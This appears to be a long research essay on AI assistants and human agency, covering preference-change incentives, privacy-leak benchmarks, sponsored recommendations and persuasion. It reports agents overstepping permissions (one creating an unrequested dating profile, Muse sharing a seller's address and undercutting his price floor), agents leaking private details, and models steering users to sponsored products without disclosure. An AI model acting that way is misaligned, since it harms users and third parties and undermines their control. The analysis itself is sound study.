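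Another approach removes the system's incentive to change people's preferences. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt observe that an action can affect a result in several ways. The mediator can satisfy Ana by finding a job that suits her, or by changing her until an available job suits her. Farquhar and his colleagues call something "delicate" if a system shouldn't use it as a means to an end, and they train the system only on effects that don't pass through anything delicate.

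For Ana, this means scoring each plan by the preferences she would have developed if the mediator had followed some default behaviour. If secure jobs would be worth only 4 points under those preferences, the mediator gains nothing by making her more cautious, and it scores higher with the plan worth 6.

A path-specific objective removes the mediator's incentive to change Ana's preferences, but it doesn't prevent accidental changes. If secure jobs suit Ana this year, the mediator may recommend them for good reasons, and she may still become more cautious. A penalty on preference change would count this against the mediator, but a path-specific objective would not.

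With either method, the designer also has to decide what to protect. The timed message exploits a passing disappointment and may leave Ana's lasting preferences unchanged, so a rule that protects only those preferences could allow it. But a penalty on changing any of her moods or beliefs would discourage the mediator from telling her anything useful.

### Which Ana is the baseline?

A penalty uses a baseline and a path-specific objective uses a default to compare Ana with how she would otherwise be. The choice of baseline or default can reverse the result. In a hypothetical case, one assistant would leave her interest in founding a company at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, and another would leave it at 70.

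| Baseline | Ana's interest at the baseline | Shift with the first assistant | Shift with the second assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she wants today | 60 | 20 | 10 |
| What she would want in a year without an assistant | 75 | 35 | 5 |
| What she would want if she knew how often new companies fail | 35 | 5 | 35 |

The second assistant interferes less under the first two baselines, but the first assistant interferes less under the third. Better data could make the numbers more accurate, but it couldn't determine which baseline to use, because each reflects a different view about which influences on a person are legitimate.

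A constraint based on Ana's current preferences would treat any change in them as suspect. It would penalise an assistant for teaching her something that changed her mind, and protect preferences she had formed under pressure from someone else.

The second baseline allows for natural change, but it also includes whatever else would have influenced her, such as her parents, her employer and advertising. It becomes harder to estimate as assistants spread, because fewer people live without one.

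The third fits what people want from a good adviser, but someone has to choose which facts to include. An assistant that told Ana how often companies fail but not how many founders enjoy the work would push her towards caution. Including every relevant fact takes us back to the fully informed Ana, and to the difficulties of finding a single informed self who can rank every life.

As with Nozick's test for threats, someone has to pick the baseline. Ana could choose her own baseline before she starts using the mediator, and review it from time to time with someone independent of the supplier. Her choice would still reflect earlier influences, but the supplier wouldn't set the standard for judging its own product.

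### A constraint or a quantity to maximise?

A designer could tell a mediator to maximise people's agency, or to pursue other aims without reducing it. Heitzig and Potham mention both uses of their metric of long-term human power. The second use would require that this power never fall below its starting level. They analyse only maximisation and warn that the constraint might be impossible to satisfy.

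Maximising options is a problem because people often use their agency to give options up. When Ana signs the papers for the company, she deliberately closes off other careers for several years. A mediator that maximised her options would have a reason to delay the registration, keep her old job open and find her training for careers she had rejected. Applying the result about six options would keep the mediator from overwhelming her, but it could still offer her six options she didn't want.

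The same problem arises when a recovering gambler asks his assistant to block betting sites. The metric gives no special weight to this goal, because it is designed to ignore which goals a user actually has. A defender of maximising could reply that the metric still counts the ability to block those sites as one of his options. But blocking them is only one possible goal, and the block might put many others out of reach.

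A constraint suits these cases better if the person can waive it. The mediator must not reduce Ana's options without her authorisation, but she may reduce them herself or tell it to do so. This combines a permission rule with a measure of her options and leaves her free to live with fewer options if she wants to.

It works less well for Ben. If Ana's assistant books the last meeting room, he loses an option that he never agreed to give up. A ban on every such loss would stop the assistant from doing almost anything. A more workable constraint would forbid only losses that Ana would have no right to impose on him herself. The assistant could then book the last room but could not lock Ben in it. The measure of options can't be used to tell which losses Ana has a right to impose, so the designer would have to rely on ordinary morality or the law.

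A constraint also gives the mediator no reason to help anyone. The assistant that left a bystander trapped in the corner reduced nobody's options compared with having no assistant. An assistant that maximised everyone's power would have moved the box. A designer who prefers the constraint could add a duty to help when the burden on the user is small, but the mediator would then have to judge who needs help, and some of the people it chose to help would rather be left alone.

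## Do today's agents stay within their permissions and keep confidences?

A formal constraint on an agent works only if someone has specified what the agent may do. Today, users often set those permissions with a casual phrase or a single tap, and two incidents from 2026 show what can happen as a result.

### A dating profile and a home address

OpenClaw is an agent that people download, connect to a language model such as ChatGPT and instruct through WhatsApp or Telegram. The Star's *Hot bots*, an AFP report from February 2026, says that Jack Luo, a 21-year-old student in California, wanted to explore what his agent could do and told it to join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and other platforms. The agent then made him a profile on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners for their users, and began screening potential dates.

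Luo's words covered dating sites, since they are platforms, but he had not expected the agent to look for a partner for him. He told AFP that he was looking for love, but that the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am, authentically". The agent had pursued a goal he had, but it presented him to strangers in a way he would not have chosen.

AFP found photographs of June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia, on one of MoltMatch's most popular profiles, under the name June Wu. Chong had not given permission, had no AI agent and used no dating apps. She said she felt "very vulnerable" and wanted the profile taken down. Andy Chun, a professor of digital innovation, thought a person had probably linked an agent to a fake X account containing her pictures, because agents on MoltMatch can only swipe, match, message and tip. If he is right, a human stole her identity and an agent then used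 it to flirt. AFP asked X, MoltMatch and Nectar AI, the company behind the site, for comment and had received no reply.

The second incident involved Muse, an agent that Meta launched in September 2026. Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let it handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, a buyer he knew nothing about was outside his house late at night. Muse had accepted the buyer's offer, agreed to a pickup and given out Robb's address. When the buyer arrived, Muse wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb wasn't there.

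Meta told Robb that the disclosure resulted from the "always allow" permissions he had granted when he first connected Muse to his Marketplace profile. He had put his pickup address in a template for replies to buyers, but he assumed that Muse would check with him before sharing it or accepting an offer. A buyer needs the seller's address, so the information and the recipient were normal for a sale, but Robb had not agreed to this sale at this time.

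Muse also broke an explicit instruction when it suggested that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set for another item. Meta acknowledged the pricing error without further comment, and it warns users that Muse can "make mistakes or take unexpected actions". Robb disconnected Muse from most of his apps but said he might use it again once it had improved.

Users and developers sometimes disagree about what permission the user gave. The columnist Jason Aten reported that Muse had watched notifications on his Mac, including messages. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone replied that the feature is "entirely opt-in" and requires the user to turn on two settings. Aten says he didn't grant those permissions. Apple then announced new controls on what agents can access on a Mac, without naming any developer.

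### How often do agents share too much?

Researchers measure how common such failures are with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that they can give to many agents. In a privacy benchmark, an invented workspace contains some facts that the agent should share and others that it should withhold. Most of these benchmarks rely on contextual integrity, so an agent leaks when it sends a fact to someone who shouldn't receive it in that context.

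Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, gave 15 agents 117 everyday requests, such as sending a colleague a list of office supplies. Each agent could read the contents of a user's personal apps, including a calendar, a to-do list and private messages, and had to write one message, calendar entry or note. A program searched the result for forbidden items, and a language model looked for paraphrases. On average the agents leaked in 67.9% of the scenarios, and 12 of the 15 leaked in more than half. Three of them illustrate how differently agents behave:

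| Model | Shared everything needed | Leaked | Refused | Leaked when it didn't refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 41.9% | 32.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

GPT-5.4 appears almost as discreet as Opus 4.7, but less so once its refusals are counted. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of all 15 at including the information a task needed and the worst at leaving out the rest, so a customer who chose an agent by task success could easily pick the least discreet one.

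Goel and Gurevych built the scenarios with a search that favoured ones where other agents had leaked, and they treat the results as a ranking. So these percentages are not estimates of what happens in ordinary use.

Some of the leaks are also debatable. In a version where agents had to click through the apps themselves, a user asked Opus 4.7 to check his to-do list and send Nora, who wanted a status update, "a quick message with the remaining". The agent sent her all 12 items, including the plumber, the vet and the dry-cleaner. The benchmark counts this as a leak because a status update shouldn't include someone's private errands. But the agent followed the user's wording literally, as Luo's agent had.

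Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 agents, using newer models and longer tasks. Each agent combines a model with a framework, the software through which the model uses tools. Their benchmark, AgentCIScope, has 936 tasks in 11 applications, including Gmail, Google Docs and Slack, which they filled with invented mail and documents. After the agent acts, another language model checks its actions against a contract, hidden from the agent, that lists what each recipient must not learn. A human who checked 50 tasks agreed with that model on 92% of them.

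In one task, a recruiting coordinator asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to write an email updating a manager on the candidates. The agent included a background-check note saying that one applicant had disclosed a criminal record. The manager was entitled to know about the applicant's qualifications and interviews, but not about the criminal record.

Leakage ranged from 32.5% of tasks for Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code framework to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's framework. All 12 agents completed more than 93% of the tasks. The framework also affected leakage, as Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw. As with the previous benchmark, the tasks are unusually hard, because Guo and colleagues worded the instructions to make oversharing more likely and kept only tasks in which a test agent had leaked.

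The agents protected obviously secret information much better than other personal details. On average, they leaked credit-card details 17.1% of the time and American social security numbers 29.4% of the time, but booking details 76.5% of the time and personal preferences 84.7%. Such an agent might protect Ben's card number but still mention the weekend job that could lead Ana to guess at his debts.

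### Small risks add up

In *PrivacyFlow*, Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026) tested whether six models would leak private information while handling mail, a calendar, notes and social media posts. The models worked through 986 sequences of about six tasks each, with new messages arriving between tasks. A language model checked everything the agent sent against a hidden list of the people allowed to know each sensitive fact.

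Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked least, completing 89.5% of the tasks but only 52.9% of the sequences without a leak. The sequence figure is close to what independent errors would produce (0.895⁶ ≈ 0.51). Kimi K2 did worst, with 68.1% of tasks and 13.0% of sequences free of leaks. Depending on the model, 86% to 92% of leaks occurred in tasks the agent completed successfully, so the user would have had no obvious reason to look for them.

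An agent can also leak a secret without stating it. In a pilot test, an OpenClaw agent sent a manager an agenda that mentioned procedural deviations and "remediation actions". The agenda never used the word "audit", but the manager could infer that he was the subject of one.

Repeating one task adds less risk than doing different tasks. When Guo and colleagues ran every task five times, the share of tasks in which Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked at least once rose from 32.5% with one run to 46.0% with five. If every task had carried an independent 32.5% risk on each run, the share would have reached 86%. The leaks therefore cluster in particular tasks, so developers can find many of them by testing.

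Long conversations are riskier than short ones. Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Loose Lips*, set up 4,410 conversations in which an agent with its user's personal details in memory had to complete a task with another agent, such as negotiating with a landlord. In some cases leakage tripled when the conversation lasted six turns instead of one. Models that shared more of the information the task required also shared more unnecessary details, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that the link between capability and leakage is a structural feature of current agents. That conclusion seems too strong, because they tested only open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and Opus 4.7 combined high task completion with low leakage in Goel and Gurevych's benchmark.

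### Other people's data and other people's agents

To protect Ben, Ana's assistant must first notice that a message is also about him. Hussain and colleagues tested eight open models on 97 invented scenarios about things like group photographs and shared calendars. Six recognised more than 90% of the time that the data concerned several people. But seven scored below 74% when asked who the other people were, and an assistant can hardly consider the interests of someone it hasn't identified.

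The largest Qwen models judged 91% to 96% of the disclosures inappropriate. That was the right answer in every scenario, so a model that objected to all sharing would have scored 100%. Two of the eight models also graded all the models' answers, including their own. The models only answered questions, and Hussain and colleagues cite earlier work that found a model's answers about privacy don't reliably predict what it does as an agent.

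Agents may also become less discreet around other agents. *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) simulated a social network like Moltbook for 25 days, with 2,533 agents running on three OpenAI models. Each agent had the private details of an invented human, and a language model checked the agents' posts for leaks of those details. Replies leaked something 12.8% of the time when the previous reply had, and 1.6% of the time when it hadn't.

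Priyanshu and colleagues interpret this eightfold difference as social contagion, but some of it probably reflects the topic. More than 16% of posts contained leaks in the community where agents introduced themselves, compared with under 2% in the communities about agents' memory and tools. Leaks would therefore tend to follow leaks in a thread of introductions even if no agent imitated another. Comparing replies to the same thread with and without the earlier leak would show how much of the difference is due to contagion.

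### Recognising a norm and following it

An agent might leak information because it can't tell that sharing it is inappropriate, or because it can tell and shares it anyway. In *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026) looked for evidence inside four open models that are small by current standards, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Researchers gave each model 500 pairs of scenarios. In one scenario of each pair, the information went to a suitable recipient under suitable conditions, and in the other it didn't. They trained a simple classifier to identify the kind of scenario from the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it reads. The classifier was almost perfect on scenarios of this type. On scenarios from another benchmark, it rated an appropriate disclosure above an inappropriate one up to 84% of the time. Yet one of the models,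 Llama 3.1 8B, disclosed private information in 42.5% of 200 role-play scenarios.

A classifier can find patterns in activations that the model never uses, so this doesn't prove that the model recognised the norm. In a further, more convincing experiment, Wang and colleagues identified directions in the activations that correspond to the type of information, the recipient and the condition of sharing. When they pushed Llama's activations along all three while it was writing, its leakage fell from 42.5% to 5%. So these patterns can influence what the model discloses, even though they often fail to prevent a leak without this intervention.

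The experiments didn't cover stronger models, but their behaviour suggests a similar gap. DeepSeek V4 Pro leaked in 92.4% of the scenarios it attempted in Goel and Gurevych's benchmark. When they instructed it to name the recipient and the applicable norms before writing, the figure fell to 29.1%. The model itself hadn't changed, so it must have been able to recognise many of the disclosures it shouldn't have made. The gap also varies widely between models. Without that instruction, Opus 4.7 leaked in only 14% of the scenarios it attempted.

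### What reduces leaks, and at what cost?

The table compares several remedies. The two studies measured leakage and task completion differently, so the rows are comparable only within a study.

| Remedy | Study | Models | Leakage | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the recipient and the norms first | Goel and Gurevych | Average of three | 51.7% → 16.2% of attempted scenarios | 63.2% → 86.3% |
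| A separate model redacts each draft | Goel and Gurevych | The same three | 37.7% → 10.2% of all scenarios | 63.3% → 22.5% |
| A general instruction to preserve privacy | Staab and colleagues | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.5% → 13.7% of tasks | 97.0% → 96.9% |
| A planning stage before acting | Staab and colleagues | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.5% → 5.0% of tasks | 97.0% → 94.2% |
| A planning stage before acting | Staab and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.2 | 30.5% → 6.0% of tasks | 90.2% → 71.6% |

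The redacting model did badly because it didn't know the task, so it also deleted information the recipient needed. Naming the recipient first had the opposite effect, probably because it made the agents consider both what that person needed to know and what to withhold.

Differences in instructions and tasks may explain why the studies seem to disagree about whether instructions help. Goel and Gurevych told the agent what to check and gave it all the relevant facts at once. Staab and colleagues told the agent to preserve privacy but not how, and it had to search for the facts over many steps. How well an instruction works also depends on the model. When Priyanshu and colleagues instructed models not to disclose private information, the number of leaking posts fell from 2,296 to 482 for GPT-5, but only from 2,624 to 2,102 for GPT-4o.

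Staab and colleagues' planning stage, PrivacyFlow, uses one copy of the model to plan and another to act. The planner rates how sensitive the task is, lists what information each recipient would get, and estimates what recipients could infer by combining it with what they already know. It then approves, blocks or revises the plan, or asks the user. This caught many leaks, but the acting copy can still depart from the plan because PrivacyFlow, unlike Ferreira's action firewall, has no check outside the model to enforce it.

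For Gemini 3.8 Flash, planning took nearly four times as long and used nearly three times as much text. Planning also made some agents less useful. GPT-5.4 completed every task fully and leaked nothing in 19.2% of sequences, down from 26.8%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's share rose from 46.1% to 54.0%.

Developers could also train models to be more discreet. Sharma and colleagues' PrivacyAlign project collected people's judgements of agents' responses on a large scale and uses them to build a reward model, a program that scores an agent's responses during training so that it learns to give ones people would approve of. This should suit norms that are hard to write down, but people don't always agree about them. One person who checked the AgentCIScope benchmark thought hotel staff could reasonably learn some of a guest's preferences in order to offer better service, although the benchmark counted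 this as a leak. If most people agreed with the checker, an agent trained on majority opinion would share those preferences even when a guest minded.

### When the agent asks first

PrivacyFlow can leave difficult decisions to the user. If disclosures the user approved count as acceptable, the share of GPT-5.4's sequences that passed both the privacy test and a modest standard of usefulness rose from 69.9% to 98.2%. But GPT-5.4 asked for approval in 89.4% of its tasks, or more than five times in a typical sequence of six tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked in about a quarter of its tasks, and its share rose from 67.8% to 79.9%.

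The user in this experiment was another language model, which readily accepted most plans. The 98.2% therefore reflects a user who approved nearly everything and researchers who counted each approval as a real decision. A person who clicked "yes" without reading would produce the same score, and the same information would reach the wrong recipient. Robb's "always allow" is more extreme, since he approved everything before there was anything to read.

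Under the same scoring, a disclosure of Ben's debts would count as authorised even if only Ana had approved it.

### What invented people cannot show

Researchers use invented people because they could hardly expose real secrets on purpose. But an invented person can't object to a disclosure or explain that it was fine. The job applicant with the criminal record, for example, might already have told the manager about it himself. To allow for differences of opinion, Guo and colleagues asked a language model to judge each disclosure as three kinds of person, from very protective of privacy to unconcerned, and kept only the facts that all three thought the agent should withhold. But three judgments from one model are likely to agree more than judgments from three different people would.

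Leakage rates also don't measure harm. A task counts as a leak whether the agent revealed a criminal record or someone's favourite kind of hotel room, and leaks in a test have no real consequences. To learn how often leaks cause harm, researchers would need records from real use, including reports from recipients and from people whose information the agent passed on. Reports from users alone wouldn't be enough, because users may not notice a leak when the task otherwise goes well, and most of the leaks in Staab and colleagues' tests occurred in such tasks.

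The benchmarks would also miss much of what went wrong for Robb. A scenario based on his sale would probably list the address as something the buyer needs, so an agent that sent it would get full marks for completing the task and no penalty for a leak. The score would not reflect that the seller hadn't agreed to the sale, or that the agent had told a stranger he was at home.

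## Whose interests do today's systems serve, and do users stay in charge?

An agent can stay within its permissions and keep its user's information private while serving someone else's interests. The ideal mediator has no interests of its own and follows the rule it announced. Today's assistants and feeds belong to companies that may earn money from advertising, commissions or the time people spend on them, and users rarely know exactly what rule the system follows.

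### How a personal agent can have divided interests

Suppose Ana asks her assistant to find an accountant for the new company. An accountant may have paid the assistant's supplier for a place in the results, or the supplier may sell its own accounting software. Even if neither is true, a supplier that profits from engagement gains when Ana keeps talking to the assistant instead of calling an accountant.

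*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives Amazon as an example. Amazon's "Buy for Me" agent, introduced in April 2025, buys products from other shops' websites without the customer leaving Amazon's app. In May 2026 Amazon made the agent part of Alexa for Shopping, which bases recommendations on a customer's shopping history, preferences and audio data. Amazon doesn't tell customers how the agent weighs its own products against alternatives, or whether advertising relationships matter. This is good evidence that Amazon has a motive to steer customers, but it doesn't show that Amazon does so.

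Assistants can also sound more like impartial advisers than they are. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,536 responses to questions about what to buy. ChatGPT stated a first-person preference in 79% of the responses where it recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for Google's AI Overviews. The recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a request. This doesn't suggest that anyone had paid for the recommendations, but a shopper who is told "I'd buy this one" could easily mistake an unstable answer for a considered judgement.

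### What happens when a sponsor pays

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when a sponsor's interest conflicts with the user's. Each model acted as a flight-booking assistant, and its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) encouraged but did not require it to favour certain airlines. The assistant had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost almost twice as much. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%.

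On average, the models recommended the expensive flight to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. Richer travellers may mind the extra cost less, but they still get nothing for it. In another experiment, users asked to book a flight that wasn't sponsored. When Opus 4.5 suggested a sponsored alternative, it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time. So even a model that seldom favours sponsors may not disclose it when it does.

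Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated these experiments with ten open models and two from OpenAI. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0% for the open models and from 53.0% to zero for the OpenAI models. Asking for a table takes little effort, but people have to suspect a problem before they do it. Maier and colleagues also doubt that it would protect people from harmful products. When a user described financial distress and the sponsors were payday lenders, the two OpenAI models promoted such loans in all 200 trials.

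Small technical choices can distort these percentages. In their first attempt, Maier and colleagues measured a sponsored-recommendation rate of 4.7%, where the original results implied about 65%, because the model grading the answers reached its length limit before giving its verdicts. If a company reports a 5% rate for its own assistant, the assistant may rarely recommend sponsored options, or the test may be faulty.

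Those experiments measured what models recommend, while *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured what people then choose. In two preregistered experiments, 2,012 frequent readers each used either a search engine or a chatbot to pick an e-book to receive. The researchers randomly made one book in five "sponsored", so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The last column gives the share of the books people named as promoted that were sponsored, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

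| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Accuracy in spotting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot did the same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

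Placing sponsored books first made little difference to how many people chose one, but persuasion by the chatbot more than doubled the share who did. The warning and labels reduced this share by less than six percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. Concealment made the chatbot less persuasive but made its persuasion harder to detect.

After choosing a book, people could keep it or take a dollar instead. When the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three persuasion conditions. Most of those who had wanted their book still wanted it, but this is weak evidence that the persuasion was harmless, for the same reason that Ana's later gratitude wouldn't show that a mediator had chosen well. However, the sponsored books were no worse than the rest, and a free e-book matters much less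 than a loan.

The chatbots in these experiments promoted products because the researchers told them to, which commercial assistants don't necessarily do. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit which found that ChatGPT displays advertisements below its answers, separate from the text the model writes. This is closer to the search engine in the table than to the persuasive chatbots. The separation therefore protects users more than a label would, as long as OpenAI keeps it.

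Advertisements can also reach an agent through its tools. Many agents call outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting models to tools and data. Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 openly accessible MCP services in November 2026 and found evidence of advertising in only 0.57% of them. The true prevalence may be higher, because they couldn't examine services that require a login. Of the 6,499 advertisements they collected, only 9.3% were explicitly labeled as sponsored, and 64.9% of the links hid their destination. Requests to buy something returned substantially different advertisements from requests for information about it.

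If Ana's assistant consults a directory of accountants through such a service, the paid entry becomes part of the text the model reads. The model may then recommend that accountant without mentioning the payment, even if the assistant's supplier has no advertising business. Pouryousef and colleagues propose putting a standard tag on each paid item, which the assistant's software could show to the user regardless of what the model writes.

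### A duty of loyalty

A solicitor who secretly took commission from the other side would breach her duty of loyalty, the obligation to put the interests of the person represented before one's own and those of third parties. Genasci Smith and colleagues want the US Congress to impose such a duty on the companies that develop and deploy AI agents. It would require them to:

- disclose referral fees, revenue sharing and other commercial relationships that could influence the agent;
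- keep the agent from steering users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests;
- use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else;
- get the user's affirmative consent before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

The first requirement would not be enough on its own, because Ana can't see the accountants her agent rejected. The small effect of the "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment supports this. A company could breach the third requirement without harming anyone. For example, using Ana's search for an accountant to plan its own accounting product would be a breach even if Ana got excellent advice.

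The proposed duty would apply only when an agent uses authority that a user has delegated to it, and would begin in regulated fields such as healthcare and finance. On a narrow reading, it would not cover a shopping assistant that recommends a product but leaves the purchase to the user, even though the experiments show that recommendations can strongly influence people's choices. A better rule would also cover any personal advice that a company presents as being in the user's interest.

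Users would also struggle to enforce the duty, because they seldom notice a breach and usually lose little from each one. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want companies to report serious incidents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, published in June 2026 and still a discussion draft in August, would require providers to register with the FTC and forbid agents from benefiting their provider at the user's expense.

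Cheong and colleagues object that the law of agency assumes one person acting for another, whereas several companies shape a single AI agent. One company trains the model, another may host it, a third writes the system prompt, and others supply the tools. If an agent picks a bad accountant for Ana, the cause could be the model's training, an instruction from the developer or a paid entry in a directory. She would need internal records from several companies to find out the cause. Liability also wouldn't deter the agent, because it has no money or reputation to lose.

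Genasci Smith and colleagues avoid the last problem by placing the duty on companies instead of software. Proof remains a problem, but the law has ways to handle it. Cheong and colleagues themselves suggest strict liability for some kinds of harm, and shifting the burden of proof to whoever controls the evidence. They also cite American investment law, which divides duties among advisers, brokers and the firms that hold clients' assets. A legislature could similarly hold the company that sells Ana the agent responsible to her for the whole product, and let it recover its losses from its suppliers. The objection is therefore a good reason to allocate the duty carefully, but not to abandon it.

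Their other worry is that complete loyalty could be dangerous, since an agent that put its user above everything would ignore safety rules to help with a crime. A duty aimed at commercial conflicts of interest would still let an agent refuse to help. But it would do little for Ben if Ana's assistant served her at his expense, so he would need some other rule to protect him.

### Feeds and what people say they want

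A platform that runs a recommender feed has a conflict of interest even when nobody pays it to promote a post, because it earns more from advertising when people stay longer. Platforms can reply that clicks show what people want more accurately than surveys do, since many people who say they want serious journalism don't read it. But people also click on things they would rather not have seen, and click data doesn't distinguish those from the things they wanted to see.

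Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues compared the two measures in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). They asked Twitter users to rate posts from their personalised feeds and from a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. Of the political posts the algorithm selected, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm selected.

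The researchers then re-ranked the posts by whether users said they wanted to see them. This reduced anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people fewer views they disagreed with. Nobody used the re-ranked feed day to day, so the study can't show whether people would have stayed satisfied with it or gone elsewhere for excitement.

In a field experiment published in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to re-rank the X feeds of about 1,250 Americans for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. Showing people less material hostile to political opponents or democratic norms made them feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and showing them more had the opposite effect. The researchers chose what to promote or demote, so this is evidence of a ranking's influence rather than of what users wanted.

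Turning an algorithm off doesn't necessarily undo its influence. In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithm used X more and moved towards more conservative positions on some issues. Those who switched it off did not move back to a comparable degree. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, which stayed in their chronological feeds. The right to turn off a recommender therefore gives users less control once it has shaped their choices.

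### Signs of lost control in real conversations

A system can weaken a person's control without a sponsor or an advertisement. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, all from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. A conversation seldom reveals someone's deepest values, so they mostly measured the potential for each kind of distortion:

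| Potential distortion | What happens in the conversation | How it might happen to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | The assistant could lead the user to false beliefs | It confirms her unfounded suspicion that colleagues are plotting against her |
| Value judgement | The user hands moral judgements to the assistant | She asks whether Ben is a bad person and adopts the verdict |
| Action | The user hands over decisions or actions that express her values | She sends Ben its message breaking off the partnership, word for word |

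One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common of the three kinds, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for reality distortion. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software.

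Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had become real, and found evidence of distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted or coached. Many regretted it immediately, with comments such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Evidence of distorted beliefs was more common, at 0.048%, but most of those people still held the beliefs and expressed no regret. Regret is therefore a poor measure of the harm, because the people most misled may never feel it.

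In a separate set of conversations where people had rated Claude's answers, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average. A company that trains an assistant to win approval could therefore make the problem worse without intending to. The share of such conversations in this set also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of people giving feedback may have changed.

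Harm may not appear in chat logs. Someone who sends a drafted message and regrets it a week later may never tell the assistant, and someone whose values shift gradually may not notice. The initial filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. The researchers therefore think their figures for actual distortion are probably too low.

The figures for severe potential could also be too high. If the rating model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. More than 95% of the model's ratings came within one level of human ratings in a check, but on a four-level scale that leaves room for such mistakes. The logs can't show what people would have done without Claude. For example, someone who regrets a message Claude wrote might have written a worse one without it.

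Tests with simulated users can examine an assistant's behaviour more systematically. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), by Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues, uses 500 simulated messages to test each of six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, avoiding manipulation of the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries. Another language model grades the answers. The 20 models tested showed low to moderate support for agency. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation, so a good total score could hide the failure that matters most to a particular user. Some of the standards are debatable, because a user who wants an answer and gets a lesson might reasonably feel that the assistant has taken over.

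An assistant that tried to change people's minds would probably often succeed. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran experiments in which nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with 19 models. Training models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more so. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

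A preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The experiments show how much users depend on the supplier's restraint, although they measure what AI can do when someone directs it to persuade, not how often ordinary assistants do this.

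### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described in 2024, comes closer to the ideal mediator. It helps small groups find common ground on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. So far it has been used mainly in experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, rather than in public decisions.

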